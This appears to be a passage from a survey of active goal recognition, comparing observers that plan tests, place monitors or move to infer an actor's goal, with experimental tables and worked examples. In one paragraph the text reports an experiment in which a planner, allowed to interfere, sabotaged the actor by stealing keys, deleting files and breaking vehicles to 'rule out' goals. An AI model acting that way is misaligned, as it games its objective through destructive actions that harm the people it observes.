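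Now suppose he has heard only the kettle filling, and all three goals are still possible. He could make either of these checks:

| Check | Goals that require it | Goals left if true | Goals left if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the water hot? | tea, coffee, bottle | tea, coffee, bottle | tea, coffee, bottle |
| Is there a tea bag in the cup? | tea | tea | tea, coffee, bottle |

Finding a tea bag rules out two goals, coffee and the bottle, because no optimal plan for either includes one. Finding hot water rules out none. The algorithm would choose to check the cup, but finding it empty also rules out no goals, since she may add the tea bag later.

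McIlraith and Scherl (2000), in *What Sensing Tells Us*, had already distinguished tests that are certain to rule something out from tests that only might. One of their examples is a car that won't start. If the radio makes a noise when turned on, the battery isn't dead. If it stays silent, the battery may be dead, but an empty fuel tank is still possible. They expected most tests to be of the second kind. The flatmate could be certain of telling tea from coffee by looking into the cup only after the woman had finished, when the answer would be of little use.

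The algorithm also ignores when each landmark is due. A full hot-water bottle is as distinctive as a tea bag in the cup, so the flatmate might check the bottle first, although it can't be full until the woman's last step. Shvo and McIlraith suggest a later version could use the order of the landmarks to test the next one due.

### When it is safe to discard a goal

A test result can eliminate a goal in two ways. It *refutes* the goal if no plan for that goal fits the observations, and it fails to *confirm* the goal if some plan fits but no optimal plan does.

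Refuting a goal is safe if the model is accurate and the observations are true, unless the actor lacks relevant information. In Shvo and McIlraith's example, the police learn that every road to the airport is blocked, which refutes the airport as a goal. But a terrorist who doesn't know the roads are blocked could still be trying to get there. The assumption that the actor knows everything relevant to its goal excludes this case.

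Eliminating a goal because it isn't confirmed also works only if the actor always follows an optimal plan. Suppose the terrorist is going to the train station but first detours to the library to collect a hidden passport, and the drone films him there. No optimal route to the station passes the library, so the police discard the true goal and put their only roadblock at the zoo. If a camera later records him near the station, they have no candidate goals left, as happened to the flatmate when the woman warmed her cup.

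Landmarks add another approximation. When a landmark for one goal turns out to be true, the algorithm *weakly eliminates* every goal that doesn't require it, even though a goal can permit a fact without requiring it. If the flatmate adds descaling the kettle to his list, a full kettle is a landmark for descaling and not for tea, so finding one would weakly eliminate tea, even though half of the optimal plans for tea involve filling the kettle. This does limited harm, because weak elimination only guides the choice of test. The recognizer in the last step decides which goals to rule out, and the 2009 method would keep tea.

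The recognizer that Shvo and McIlraith used for their main results takes a different risk. Vered, Pereira and colleagues, in *Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks*, describe how it combines mirroring with landmarks. Once the actor has passed the last landmark for a goal, the recognizer permanently removes that goal, on the assumption that the actor won't turn back. They tested it on suboptimal plans, with these results in three domains:

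| Domain | True goal kept, with pruning | True goal kept, mirroring alone | True goal ranked first, with pruning | True goal ranked first, mirroring alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with keys | 56% | 87% | 46% | 37% |
| Package delivery | 62% | 95% | 49% | 27% |
| Computer intrusion | 76% | 100% | 67% | 55% |

The figures are averages over all steps where the recognizer gave an answer. With pruning, the recognizer ranked the true goal first more often, but it also discarded that goal far more often. Pruning is therefore a bad choice for an observer that needs to consider every serious possibility.

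Shvo and McIlraith used only optimal plans in their experiments, so neither of their recognizers ever discarded the true goal. They acknowledge that the assumption of optimality can be too strong. Elhadad and colleagues give exploration, sensor noise and habit as reasons real agents often depart systematically from the shortest path.

### How much earlier the active observer knew

The experiments covered 15 problems in each of seven domains. Two observers received the actor's actions one at a time, and the active observer could also carry out tests. It could inspect server logs in the intrusion domain, check whether keys were missing in the navigation domain, and read warehouse logs or contact control towers in the transport domains.

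The table shows the average share of observations that remained when the recognizer settled on the true goal. A higher figure means earlier recognition, and a failure counts as zero.

| Domain | Candidate goals | Observations | Passive observer | Active observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 11.5 | 66.3% | 79.4% |
| Navigation with keys | 7.5 | 19.2 | 40.2% | 51.7% |
| Package delivery | 10 | 18.7 | 48.3% | 61.4% |
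| Escaping terrorist | 6 | 7.3 | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| Depots | 8.5 | 24.1 | 37.8% | 52.4% |
| Dockside robots | 6.5 | 38.6 | 44.1% | 65.9% |
| Air travel | 7.5 | 13.3 | 62.7% | 73.2% |

The average gain is about 13 percentage points, which amounts to roughly eight observations for the dockside robots but less than half an observation for the terrorist.

The active observer had a larger advantage in ruling out wrong goals. In the navigation domain, after 20% of the observations, about 10% of the wrong goals remained for the active observer and 80% for the passive one. With an average of 7.5 candidate goals, that leaves less than one wrong goal for the active observer and about five for the passive one. An observer that can prepare for two possibilities at once would benefit well before it was sure of the goal.

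These results probably overstate the benefit, for two reasons. The first is that the actor didn't move while the observer planned and carried out a test, so in effect the drone reached the library instantly. Shvo and McIlraith warn that an observer may not recognize goals earlier once planning and travel take time.

The other reason is how they simulated the tests. If the tested landmark belonged to the true goal, the program chose the result at random, and otherwise the result was negative. As they describe it, the result didn't depend on how far the actor had got, so a test could reveal a landmark before the actor had reached it. That would make recognition look earlier than it could be. The procedure also ruled out misleading results, such as a full kettle being taken as a sign of descaling when the woman is making tea.

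Shvo and McIlraith also did not compare their observer with one that chose its tests at random. The experiments show that extra information helps, but not how much of the gain comes from using landmarks to choose what to check.

Shvo and McIlraith then simulated a sensor failure in the navigation, delivery and terrorist domains. They cut off the regular observations at a random point while more than one goal was still possible. With no new observations, the passive observer's list of possible goals could not change. The active observer kept testing and eventually identified the true goal. It was almost bound to succeed in the simulation, since only landmarks of the true goal could give a positive result. The experiment still illustrates the basic case for an active observer, because better reasoning would not have helped the passive one.

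In the last experiment, Shvo and McIlraith gave the observer ways to interfere. It could change locks and steal keys, shut down servers and delete files, or break delivery vehicles. Each of these actions made *done* true directly and could make some of the actor's goals impossible. Without the rule against interference, the planner used them whenever it could, because sabotage was certain to achieve *done* and sensing wasn't. Shvo and McIlraith had built that incentive into the actions, but the result shows that a planner told to "rule out a goal" may do so by making the goal impossible instead of finding out whether the actor is pursuing it.

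The computation was manageable. The planner took less than three seconds to produce each observer plan, and a full step took between 1.7 and 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 for the passive observer. With the 2009 recognizer, a step took tens or hundreds of seconds on the larger problems. The planning tasks were simple, though, and in the worst case the time needed to plan with sensing grows doubly exponentially with problem size.

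### What a set of goals leaves out

Elimination needs no priors and no estimates of how often a sensor fails, but it gives the observer no way to rank the goals that remain. If the police have ruled out the bus, they have no basis for choosing between the airport and the train station, even if one is nine times as likely as the other. The recognizer by Vered and colleagues returns probabilities, but the algorithm doesn't use them to choose tests.

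The observer also gains very little information from a negative result. Suppose the three goals are equally likely, and a terrorist heading for the airport would be at the library half the time when the drone looked. By Bayes' rule, one look that doesn't find him there lowers the probability of the airport from 0.33 to 0.2, and three independent ones lower it to about 0.06. An observer that only eliminates goals would still keep all three, because the terrorist might not have reached the library yet. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method has no probabilistic formulation, unlike the model that Amato and Baisero proposed at about the same time.

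Without probabilities, it is also hard to choose a good test. The preference for landmarks that few goals share maximizes how many goals a positive result removes, but it ignores how unlikely that result is. Take eight equally likely goals, and assume that the actor has already reached the landmark being tested if the goal requires it. Suppose also that a positive result removes every goal that doesn't require the landmark, while a negative one removes nothing. If k goals share the landmark, the expected number left is

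(k/8) · k + (1 − k/8) · 8.

This is about 7.1 for a landmark that belongs to one goal and 6 for a landmark that four goals share, so the less distinctive landmark is the better one to check. McIlraith and Scherl had similarly written that an ideal test would refute half the hypotheses whatever its result. Shvo and McIlraith note that an observer with probabilities could choose the test with the greatest expected information gain and could weigh noisy results as evidence.

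Probabilities wouldn't by themselves solve the problem of the inefficient actor. Masters and Sardina give an example in which an actor walks to a point on the way to one of three goals, then repeatedly loops back to it. The loops give no information about the goal, but with β at 0.1, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula raises the probability of the leading goal from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.48 on the tenth. The other two goals remain candidates, though, so a later observation can still change the ranking.

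The algorithm also can't determine whether another test is worth doing. If the flatmate only wants to get the milk out, and the woman takes milk in both tea and coffee, he can help without knowing which she is making. The algorithm would still have him look in the cup. Shvo and McIlraith recognize that different goals often share steps, so an observer may be able to help before it has identified a single goal. They suggest a planner that weighs sensing against helping, taking into account time, money and the actor's frustration, but they leave this for future work.

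## Choosing where to look when the actor is hidden

An observer with its own tasks has to decide when watching the actor is worth interrupting them. Shvo and McIlraith left that decision for future work, but Amato and Baisero (2019) had proposed a model of it the year before, in a paper also called *Active Goal Recognition*. In their example, a robot has to clean a bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen and open whichever of two doors a person is about to leave through. The robot can't clean the bathroom while it follows the person around, but it has to look at some point to learn which door to open.

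### Watching while doing another job

Amato and Baisero treat this problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of choosing actions when the true state is hidden. The observer keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it after each action and observation. Each state consists of the observer's situation, the actor's situation and the actor's goal, which never changes. The observer always knows its own situation, but it learns the actor's situation only by taking an action to look or by being in the right place, such as within sight of the actor.

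The designer gives each of the observer's actions a reward. In the first of two test domains, the actor walks along a corridor of 21 cells, each with a door, and waits at the door it wants. The observer is somewhere else and can do these things:

| Observer's action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Work on its own task | 10 |
| Look at the actor's position | −2 |
| Open the right door while the actor is at it | 100 |
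| Open a door in any other case | −100 |

Looking gives the observer 12 less reward than working, which gives 10. The table also determines how sure the observer must be before opening a door. If we consider only the current step, opening a door that has probability p of being right is better than working when 100p − 100(1 − p) > 10, which means p > 0.55. If the designer raised the penalty to 1,000, the observer would need to be about 92% sure. Amato and Baisero chose all the numbers in the table by hand.

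A standard solver, SARSOP, then computed a policy. Under this policy, the observer works for the first few steps, when looking would probably reveal little about where the actor will stop, and then looks. If the actor is waiting at a door, the observer opens it. Otherwise, the observer goes back to work and checks again a few steps later.

In the second domain, the actor visits four stations on a map and waits at the last one, its goal, for the observer's help. The observer earns its own rewards at a workplace with no view of the stations, so it has to leave work to see them. It works until the actor should be near the last station, then goes to find the actor. It helps between steps 13 and 16, compared with steps 12 to 14 for an observer that always knows where the actor is.

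The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 runs for this observer and three others.

| Observer | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the actor at all times for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances both tasks | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Does only its own work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Does only goal recognition | 68.1 | 53.3 |

The balancing observer loses little by looking only occasionally. In the corridor, it falls 17.8 short of the observer that gets information without penalty, a gap about equal to the penalty for one or two looks. It becomes certain of the goal later than the observer that only does recognition, but still in time to act.

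Some of this follows from the design, since a solver that optimizes over both tasks should do at least as well as one that must neglect one of them. Amato and Baisero suggest using the comparison to check the rewards. If the balancing observer scores about the same as one that ignores the actor, the designer has probably set the reward for recognition too low. The actor in these domains also moves predictably, and every look gives its exact position.

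The method didn't scale, either. The map has 6,084 states, and SARSOP couldn't solve versions with more than about 6,000. Amato and Baisero expected better results from online planners, which choose one action at a time instead of computing a complete policy in advance.

In *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants*, Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) used an online planner to run this kind of model on a physical robot. A worker assembles one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden shelter, from coloured parts. Some parts belong to both types and some to only one. The robot checks two overhead cameras and fetches missing parts. The penalty is 0.5 for a look and 10 for fetching a part without enough information, so the robot tends to bring the shared parts first and to wait before bringing a distinctive one.

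In a simulation of one such scenario, the worker finished the hotel in all 20 runs. An average run took 344 seconds, and the worker spent 227 of them waiting for parts. Saborío and colleagues attribute the waiting to slow planning and a slow, cautious robot. The completion rate doesn't show that recognizing the hotel type helped, because the worker could also have finished if the robot had simply fetched every missing part, which would have meant bringing three parts instead of two.

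### Where to put a single monitor

Zhang and colleagues, who also criticized earlier recognizers for assuming a static observer, object to hand-set rewards because they depend heavily on domain knowledge. In their 2025 framework, Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition, the observer's only task is to identify the goal, so its reward can be based solely on how well it does so.

In their introductory example, an actor walks to one of two goals, A or B. The observer can place one monitor, which triggers if the actor crosses its cell, and gets no other information. One possible cell lies on the best routes to both goals, while another, off to the side, lies only on the way to A. The actor is more likely to cross the shared cell, but the observer would learn almost nothing from this about which goal the actor is heading for.

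Zhang and colleagues give no numbers for this example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the goals are equally likely. An actor heading for A crosses the side cell with probability 0.8, and one heading for B never does. Either actor crosses the shared cell with probability 0.9.

| Monitor | Result | Probability of result | Belief in A | Belief in B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side cell | triggers | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
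| Side cell | silent | 0.6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0.72 |
| Shared cell | triggers | 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Shared cell | silent | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The monitor's failure to trigger at the side cell is negative evidence, like the astronaut's failure to start the oxygen generator. A and B each had a probability of 0.5 beforehand. Only a fifth of actors heading for A avoid the side cell, so A's weight falls to 0.1 while B's stays at 0.5. Normalizing these weights gives probabilities of 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B.

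The last column comes from the reward in the framework. Ideally, the observer would receive a reward equal to the probability it gives the true goal, but it doesn't know which goal that is. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the average over all goals, weighting each by its current probability b(g):

R = Σ b(g) · b(g) = Σ b(g)².

With two goals, R is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain of the actor's goal. The side cell has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.83, and the shared cell has 0.5. The observer should therefore put the monitor on the side cell, even though the actor is less likely to go there.

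By this measure alone, the best place for the monitor would be goal A. It would always trigger for A and never for B, so the expected reward would be 1, but the observer would have to wait until the end. To favour early recognition, the observer adds up R over all future steps, usually giving later steps less weight. Suppose the walk takes ten steps, all weighted equally, and the actor would reach the side cell at step 4. With a monitor at the side cell, R is 0.5 for each of the first three steps and 0.83 for each of the other seven, for a total of 7.3. With a monitor at goal A, R is 0.5 for each of the first nine steps and 1 for the last, for a total of 5.5.

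### Keeping track of an actor out of sight

An observer that can move needs to know what silence means from each place it might stand, which depends on where the actor could be by now. Zhang and colleagues' observer therefore keeps a *joint belief*, a probability for every combination of the actor's state s and goal g. It updates this joint belief in two steps:

1. **Predict.** It works out where an actor with each goal would go next:
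   predicted(s, g) = Σ P(s | s′, g) · j(s′, g),
   where j is the old joint belief and the sum runs over the actor's possible previous states s′.
2. **Correct.** It multiplies each predicted probability by P(o | s, u), the probability of the new observation o if the actor is in state s and the observer is in state u. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Adding up the joint belief over all the actor's possible states gives the probability of each goal.

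Suppose the flatmate knows that the woman is standing in the hall and is equally likely to be going to the kitchen or the bathroom. He expects her to take the next step toward her goal with probability 0.9 and to pause with probability 0.1. He can point a camera at the kitchen door or at the hall. Suppose the camera then shows nobody.

| Where she is, and her goal | Predicted | After an empty kitchen door | After an empty hall |
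|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen door, going to the kitchen | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hall, going to the kitchen | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Bathroom door, going to the bathroom | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hall, going to the bathroom | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |

Seeing no one at the kitchen door raises the probability that she wanted the bathroom from 0.5 to 0.91. Seeing no one in the hall leaves it at 0.5, because she would have left the hall whichever room she wanted. If the camera missed her one time in five, seeing no one at the kitchen door would raise the probability only to 0.78.

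This framework does not distinguish sensing actions from other actions. Anything that changes the observer's state, such as a step or a turn, can change what it perceives next. The observer still needs a model of how the actor behaves, which provides the 0.9 and 0.1 in this example.

### Searching through imagined sightings

The observer should choose the action that leads to the highest total reward, but finding it exactly would require considering every sequence of future actions and observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. *Monte Carlo tree search* avoids this by simulating a limited number of futures, with more of them devoted to promising actions. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) divides the usual method into four steps: selecting a path through the tree, adding a node, simulating what would follow, and passing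 the result back up the tree.

Rewards that depend on beliefs complicate the search. A standard version for POMDPs, called POMCP, follows one imagined state at a time. A single state already includes the actor's goal, so it can't show how uncertain the observer would be. POMCP does collect the states it has visited, but *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) points out that this collection isn't enough to estimate the belief correctly. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the full joint belief at each point in the tree. One round of their search works like this:

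1. Starting from the current belief, the observer picks an action to try. It favours actions that have done well so far but also tries neglected ones.
2. It predicts the actor's movement and randomly draws a goal, a position for the actor and the observation that would result.
3. It updates the joint belief as if it had really made that observation.
4. If the search has been here before, it picks another action and continues. If the situation is new, it stops and uses the immediate reward as a first estimate of its value.
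5. It averages the result into the estimates for the actions that led there.

After 100 rounds, the observer takes the action with the highest estimate, receives a real observation and searches again.

Planning online this way makes it possible to handle much larger problems. Zhang and colleagues' larger test grid has 400 cells, and each agent can face in four directions. With three goals, the joint belief has up to 4,800 entries. Including the observer's own state brings the full problem to as many as 7.7 million states, over a thousand times as many as SARSOP could handle in Amato and Baisero's map domain.

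### Following the actor across a grid

The tests used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells with obstacles. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it, except where an obstacle blocked the view. The observer could pass through obstacles, but the actor couldn't. The observer started facing the actor from 3, 5 or 7 cells away on the small grid, and from 3, 5 or 10 on the large one. Each of these six settings had 50 instances, with five tasks on each of ten layouts. The actor took the best route according to a cost map that the observer didn't know, so the actor's path often looked inefficient.

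Zhang and colleagues compared four observers. Two used a passive recognizer adapted from Masters and Sardina's version of the cost difference. This recognizer uses only sightings of the actor as evidence. One of the two observers moved at random, and the other searched for the actor and then followed it. The remaining two observers kept a joint belief. One greedily headed for the actor's most likely position, and the other used tree search.

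The main measure, *convergence*, is the share of the episode that remains when the probability of the true goal reaches 0.5 and stays there. It is zero if that never happens. The second figure in each cell below is the share of instances in which the observer gave the true goal a final probability above 0.5.

| Grid and starting distance | Passive, random moves | Passive, follows actor | Joint belief, greedy | Joint belief, tree search |
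|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 cells | 0.12, 24% | 0.26, 66% | 0.35, 82% | 0.39, 82% |
| Small, 5 cells | 0.03, 12% | 0.14, 46% | 0.27, 76% | 0.22, 70% |
| Small, 7 cells | 0.03, 18% | 0.09, 34% | 0.24, 68% | 0.21, 66% |
| Large, 3 cells | 0.21, 28% | 0.31, 54% | 0.45, 80% | 0.51, 86% |
| Large, 5 cells | 0.09, 16% | 0.12, 24% | 0.31, 70% | 0.30, 60% |
| Large, 10 cells | 0.06, 12% | 0.08, 16% | 0.22, 60% | 0.12, 30% |

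(The lowest success rates are worse than the 33% one would get by guessing, but only because a passive observer that never sees the actor leaves each goal at one in three and so never passes the threshold.)

Both joint-belief observers did better than both passive ones in every setting. Tree search did best when the actor started nearby, and the greedy observer did best in the other settings. With 50 instances per setting, some of these differences are too small to mean much. On the large grid with a near start, for example, tree search succeeded in only three more cases than the greedy observer. In the hardest setting, though, the greedy observer succeeded in 30 cases and tree search in 15.

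### What came from moving and what from inference

The two passive observers differ only in how they move, so following the actor accounts for the rise in convergence from 0.12 to 0.26 in the first row of the table. The greedy observer both moves differently and draws conclusions differently, so the further rise to 0.35 could come from either change.

To separate the effect of the inference method from that of the observer's movement, Zhang and colleagues recorded what each of the four observers saw and ran both inference methods on the same recordings. The joint belief converged earlier in every setting, whichever observer had made the recording. Part of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on where the observer goes, and a fixed camera could benefit from it too.

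Zhang and colleagues say that the joint belief does better mainly because it uses the absence of a sighting as evidence, whereas the passive method ignores every moment when the actor is out of view. That is plausible, since the actor was often out of view in these tests. But the two methods also model the actor differently. The passive method compares route costs, while the joint belief assumes that the actor usually takes the best step and occasionally a random one. Testing a joint belief that ignored moments without a sighting would have shown how much each difference matters.

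The experiment also has no static observer. The weakest baseline moves at random, so it can easily turn away from an actor it was facing at the start. A static observer might have done better, at least when the actor started three cells away. The results therefore don't show how much the active observer gains over a static one.

### Why tree search lost to a simple rule

The tree search searched an average of eight steps ahead on the small grid and only four on the large one. In the hardest setting, the actor starts ten cells away and the observer can see about five cells ahead. Even if the actor stayed put, the observer would need about five steps to see it, so a four-step search would usually end before reaching a simulated sighting and would score every action about the same. The greedy observer avoids this problem because it always has a location to head for.

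One hundred rounds cover little of a tree like this. The observer has four actions, so there are 256 sequences of four actions, even without counting what it might see after each action. Zhang and colleagues suggest methods that prune the tree and search deeper.

The reward may not be tree search's main problem. Tree search still did worse than the greedy observer when given the same reward, which is higher the closer the observer gets to the actor's most likely position. The version in the table also had guidance beyond the probability of the goal. Its reward included a term for uncertainty about the actor's position, so locating the actor was partly a goal in itself.

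The greedy rule does well here partly because the test suits it. An observer that can pass through walls and keep the actor in view will usually find out where the actor is going. In the one-monitor example, an observer following the same rule would choose the shared cell, because the actor is most likely to be there, and would learn nothing. A test with fixed cameras, or with a limited number of looks, would better show what planning adds.

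### Learning how different actors behave

The accuracy of the joint belief depends on its model of the actor. One person going for coffee may walk straight to the machine, while another checks email first. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, add a hidden *behaviour type* τ, which stays the same throughout an episode. One type of actor, for example, avoids walls. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of position, goal and type, j(s, g, τ), and updates it in the same two steps.

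They also replaced the handwritten actor model and observer policy with learned ones. For the actor model, they trained a vision-language model on recorded paths labelled with the actor's goal and type. Given a picture of the grid and a text description of the goal and type, it predicts the actor's next action. Running it for every place a hidden actor might be would take too long, so the observer uses it only when the actor is in view. The observer learned through reinforcement learning to choose its moves from an image of its current beliefs, with rewards for keeping the actor in view and reducing uncertainty about the goal.

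They tested four versions on 1,535 instances covering three grid sizes, three starting distances and four behaviour types. The table gives convergence as a percentage, averaged here over the grid sizes.

| Starting distance | All handwritten | Learned actor model, always trusted | Learned actor model, trusted only when confident | Learned observer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 37.3 | 30.7 | 38.7 | 36.3 |
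| 5 cells | 29.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| 7 cells | 22.7 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 23.3 |

The learned actor model made recognition worse in all nine combinations of grid size and distance when the observer always relied on it. Each new belief is computed from the last one, so one bad prediction can make later beliefs wrong too. When the observer replaced uncertain predictions with a simple rule based on distance, recognition no longer got worse, but it was little better than with the handwritten model. The learned policy did best on the two larger grids when the actor started five or seven cells away. Tree search had done poorly under those conditions in the earlier tests, although the largest grid here was only 15 by 15.

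The handwritten version averaged 29.9 over all nine combinations, the cautious learned model 30.3 and the learned policy 30.7. The differences are small for the amount of training involved. The experiment doesn't isolate how much the observer gains from tracking the actor's type. Since the training and test actors came from the same generator, the results may not carry over to people, whose habits are unlikely to fall into four known types.

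### Actors who react to the observer

Both frameworks keep the keyhole assumption that the actor behaves the same way wherever the observer goes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a drone watching from high above. The assumption is much less plausible for a robot that follows someone around a room.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, studied an actor who reacts to the observer. In their game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker tries to catch a hider, a second robot that a person steers along one of several possible routes. When the hider sees the seeker, it flees and then returns to its route. A seeker that simply chased the hider kept triggering this reaction, and its estimate of the route became inaccurate. The greedy observer from the grid tests, which always heads for the actor's most likely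 position, could have the same problem.

Ghose and colleagues' seeker uses the hider's reaction instead. It looks for *critical decision points*, places where hiders with different routes would go different ways. It shows itself to drive the hider toward one of these points, then slips out of view and watches which way the hider goes. In 30 trials with physical robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps. The direct chase took 24 steps longer, and random exploration took 39 steps longer. But the seeker knew all the possible routes in advance, and one of the researchers steered the hider. An opponent who understood the strategy could deliberately set off the wrong way.

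The keyhole assumption can also fail when the actor is cooperative, because help changes what it still has to do. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a helper that opens locked doors for an actor whose goal it doesn't know. In one example, the actor needs 17 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach its goal. If the helper opens the door first, the actor changes its plan and needs only 11. Its earlier steps toward the key no longer fit the best plan, even though they made sense at the time. The helper therefore restarts recognition after every such change, using its latest probabilities as the new priors and measuring plan costs from the new state.

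Shen and colleagues also point out that watching the actor can conflict with helping it. The helper may predict the goal better by staying near the actor, while the door that needs opening is on the other side of the grid. Their own helper avoids the hardest form of this choice because it always sees the whole grid, so it can open a door without losing sight of the actor.
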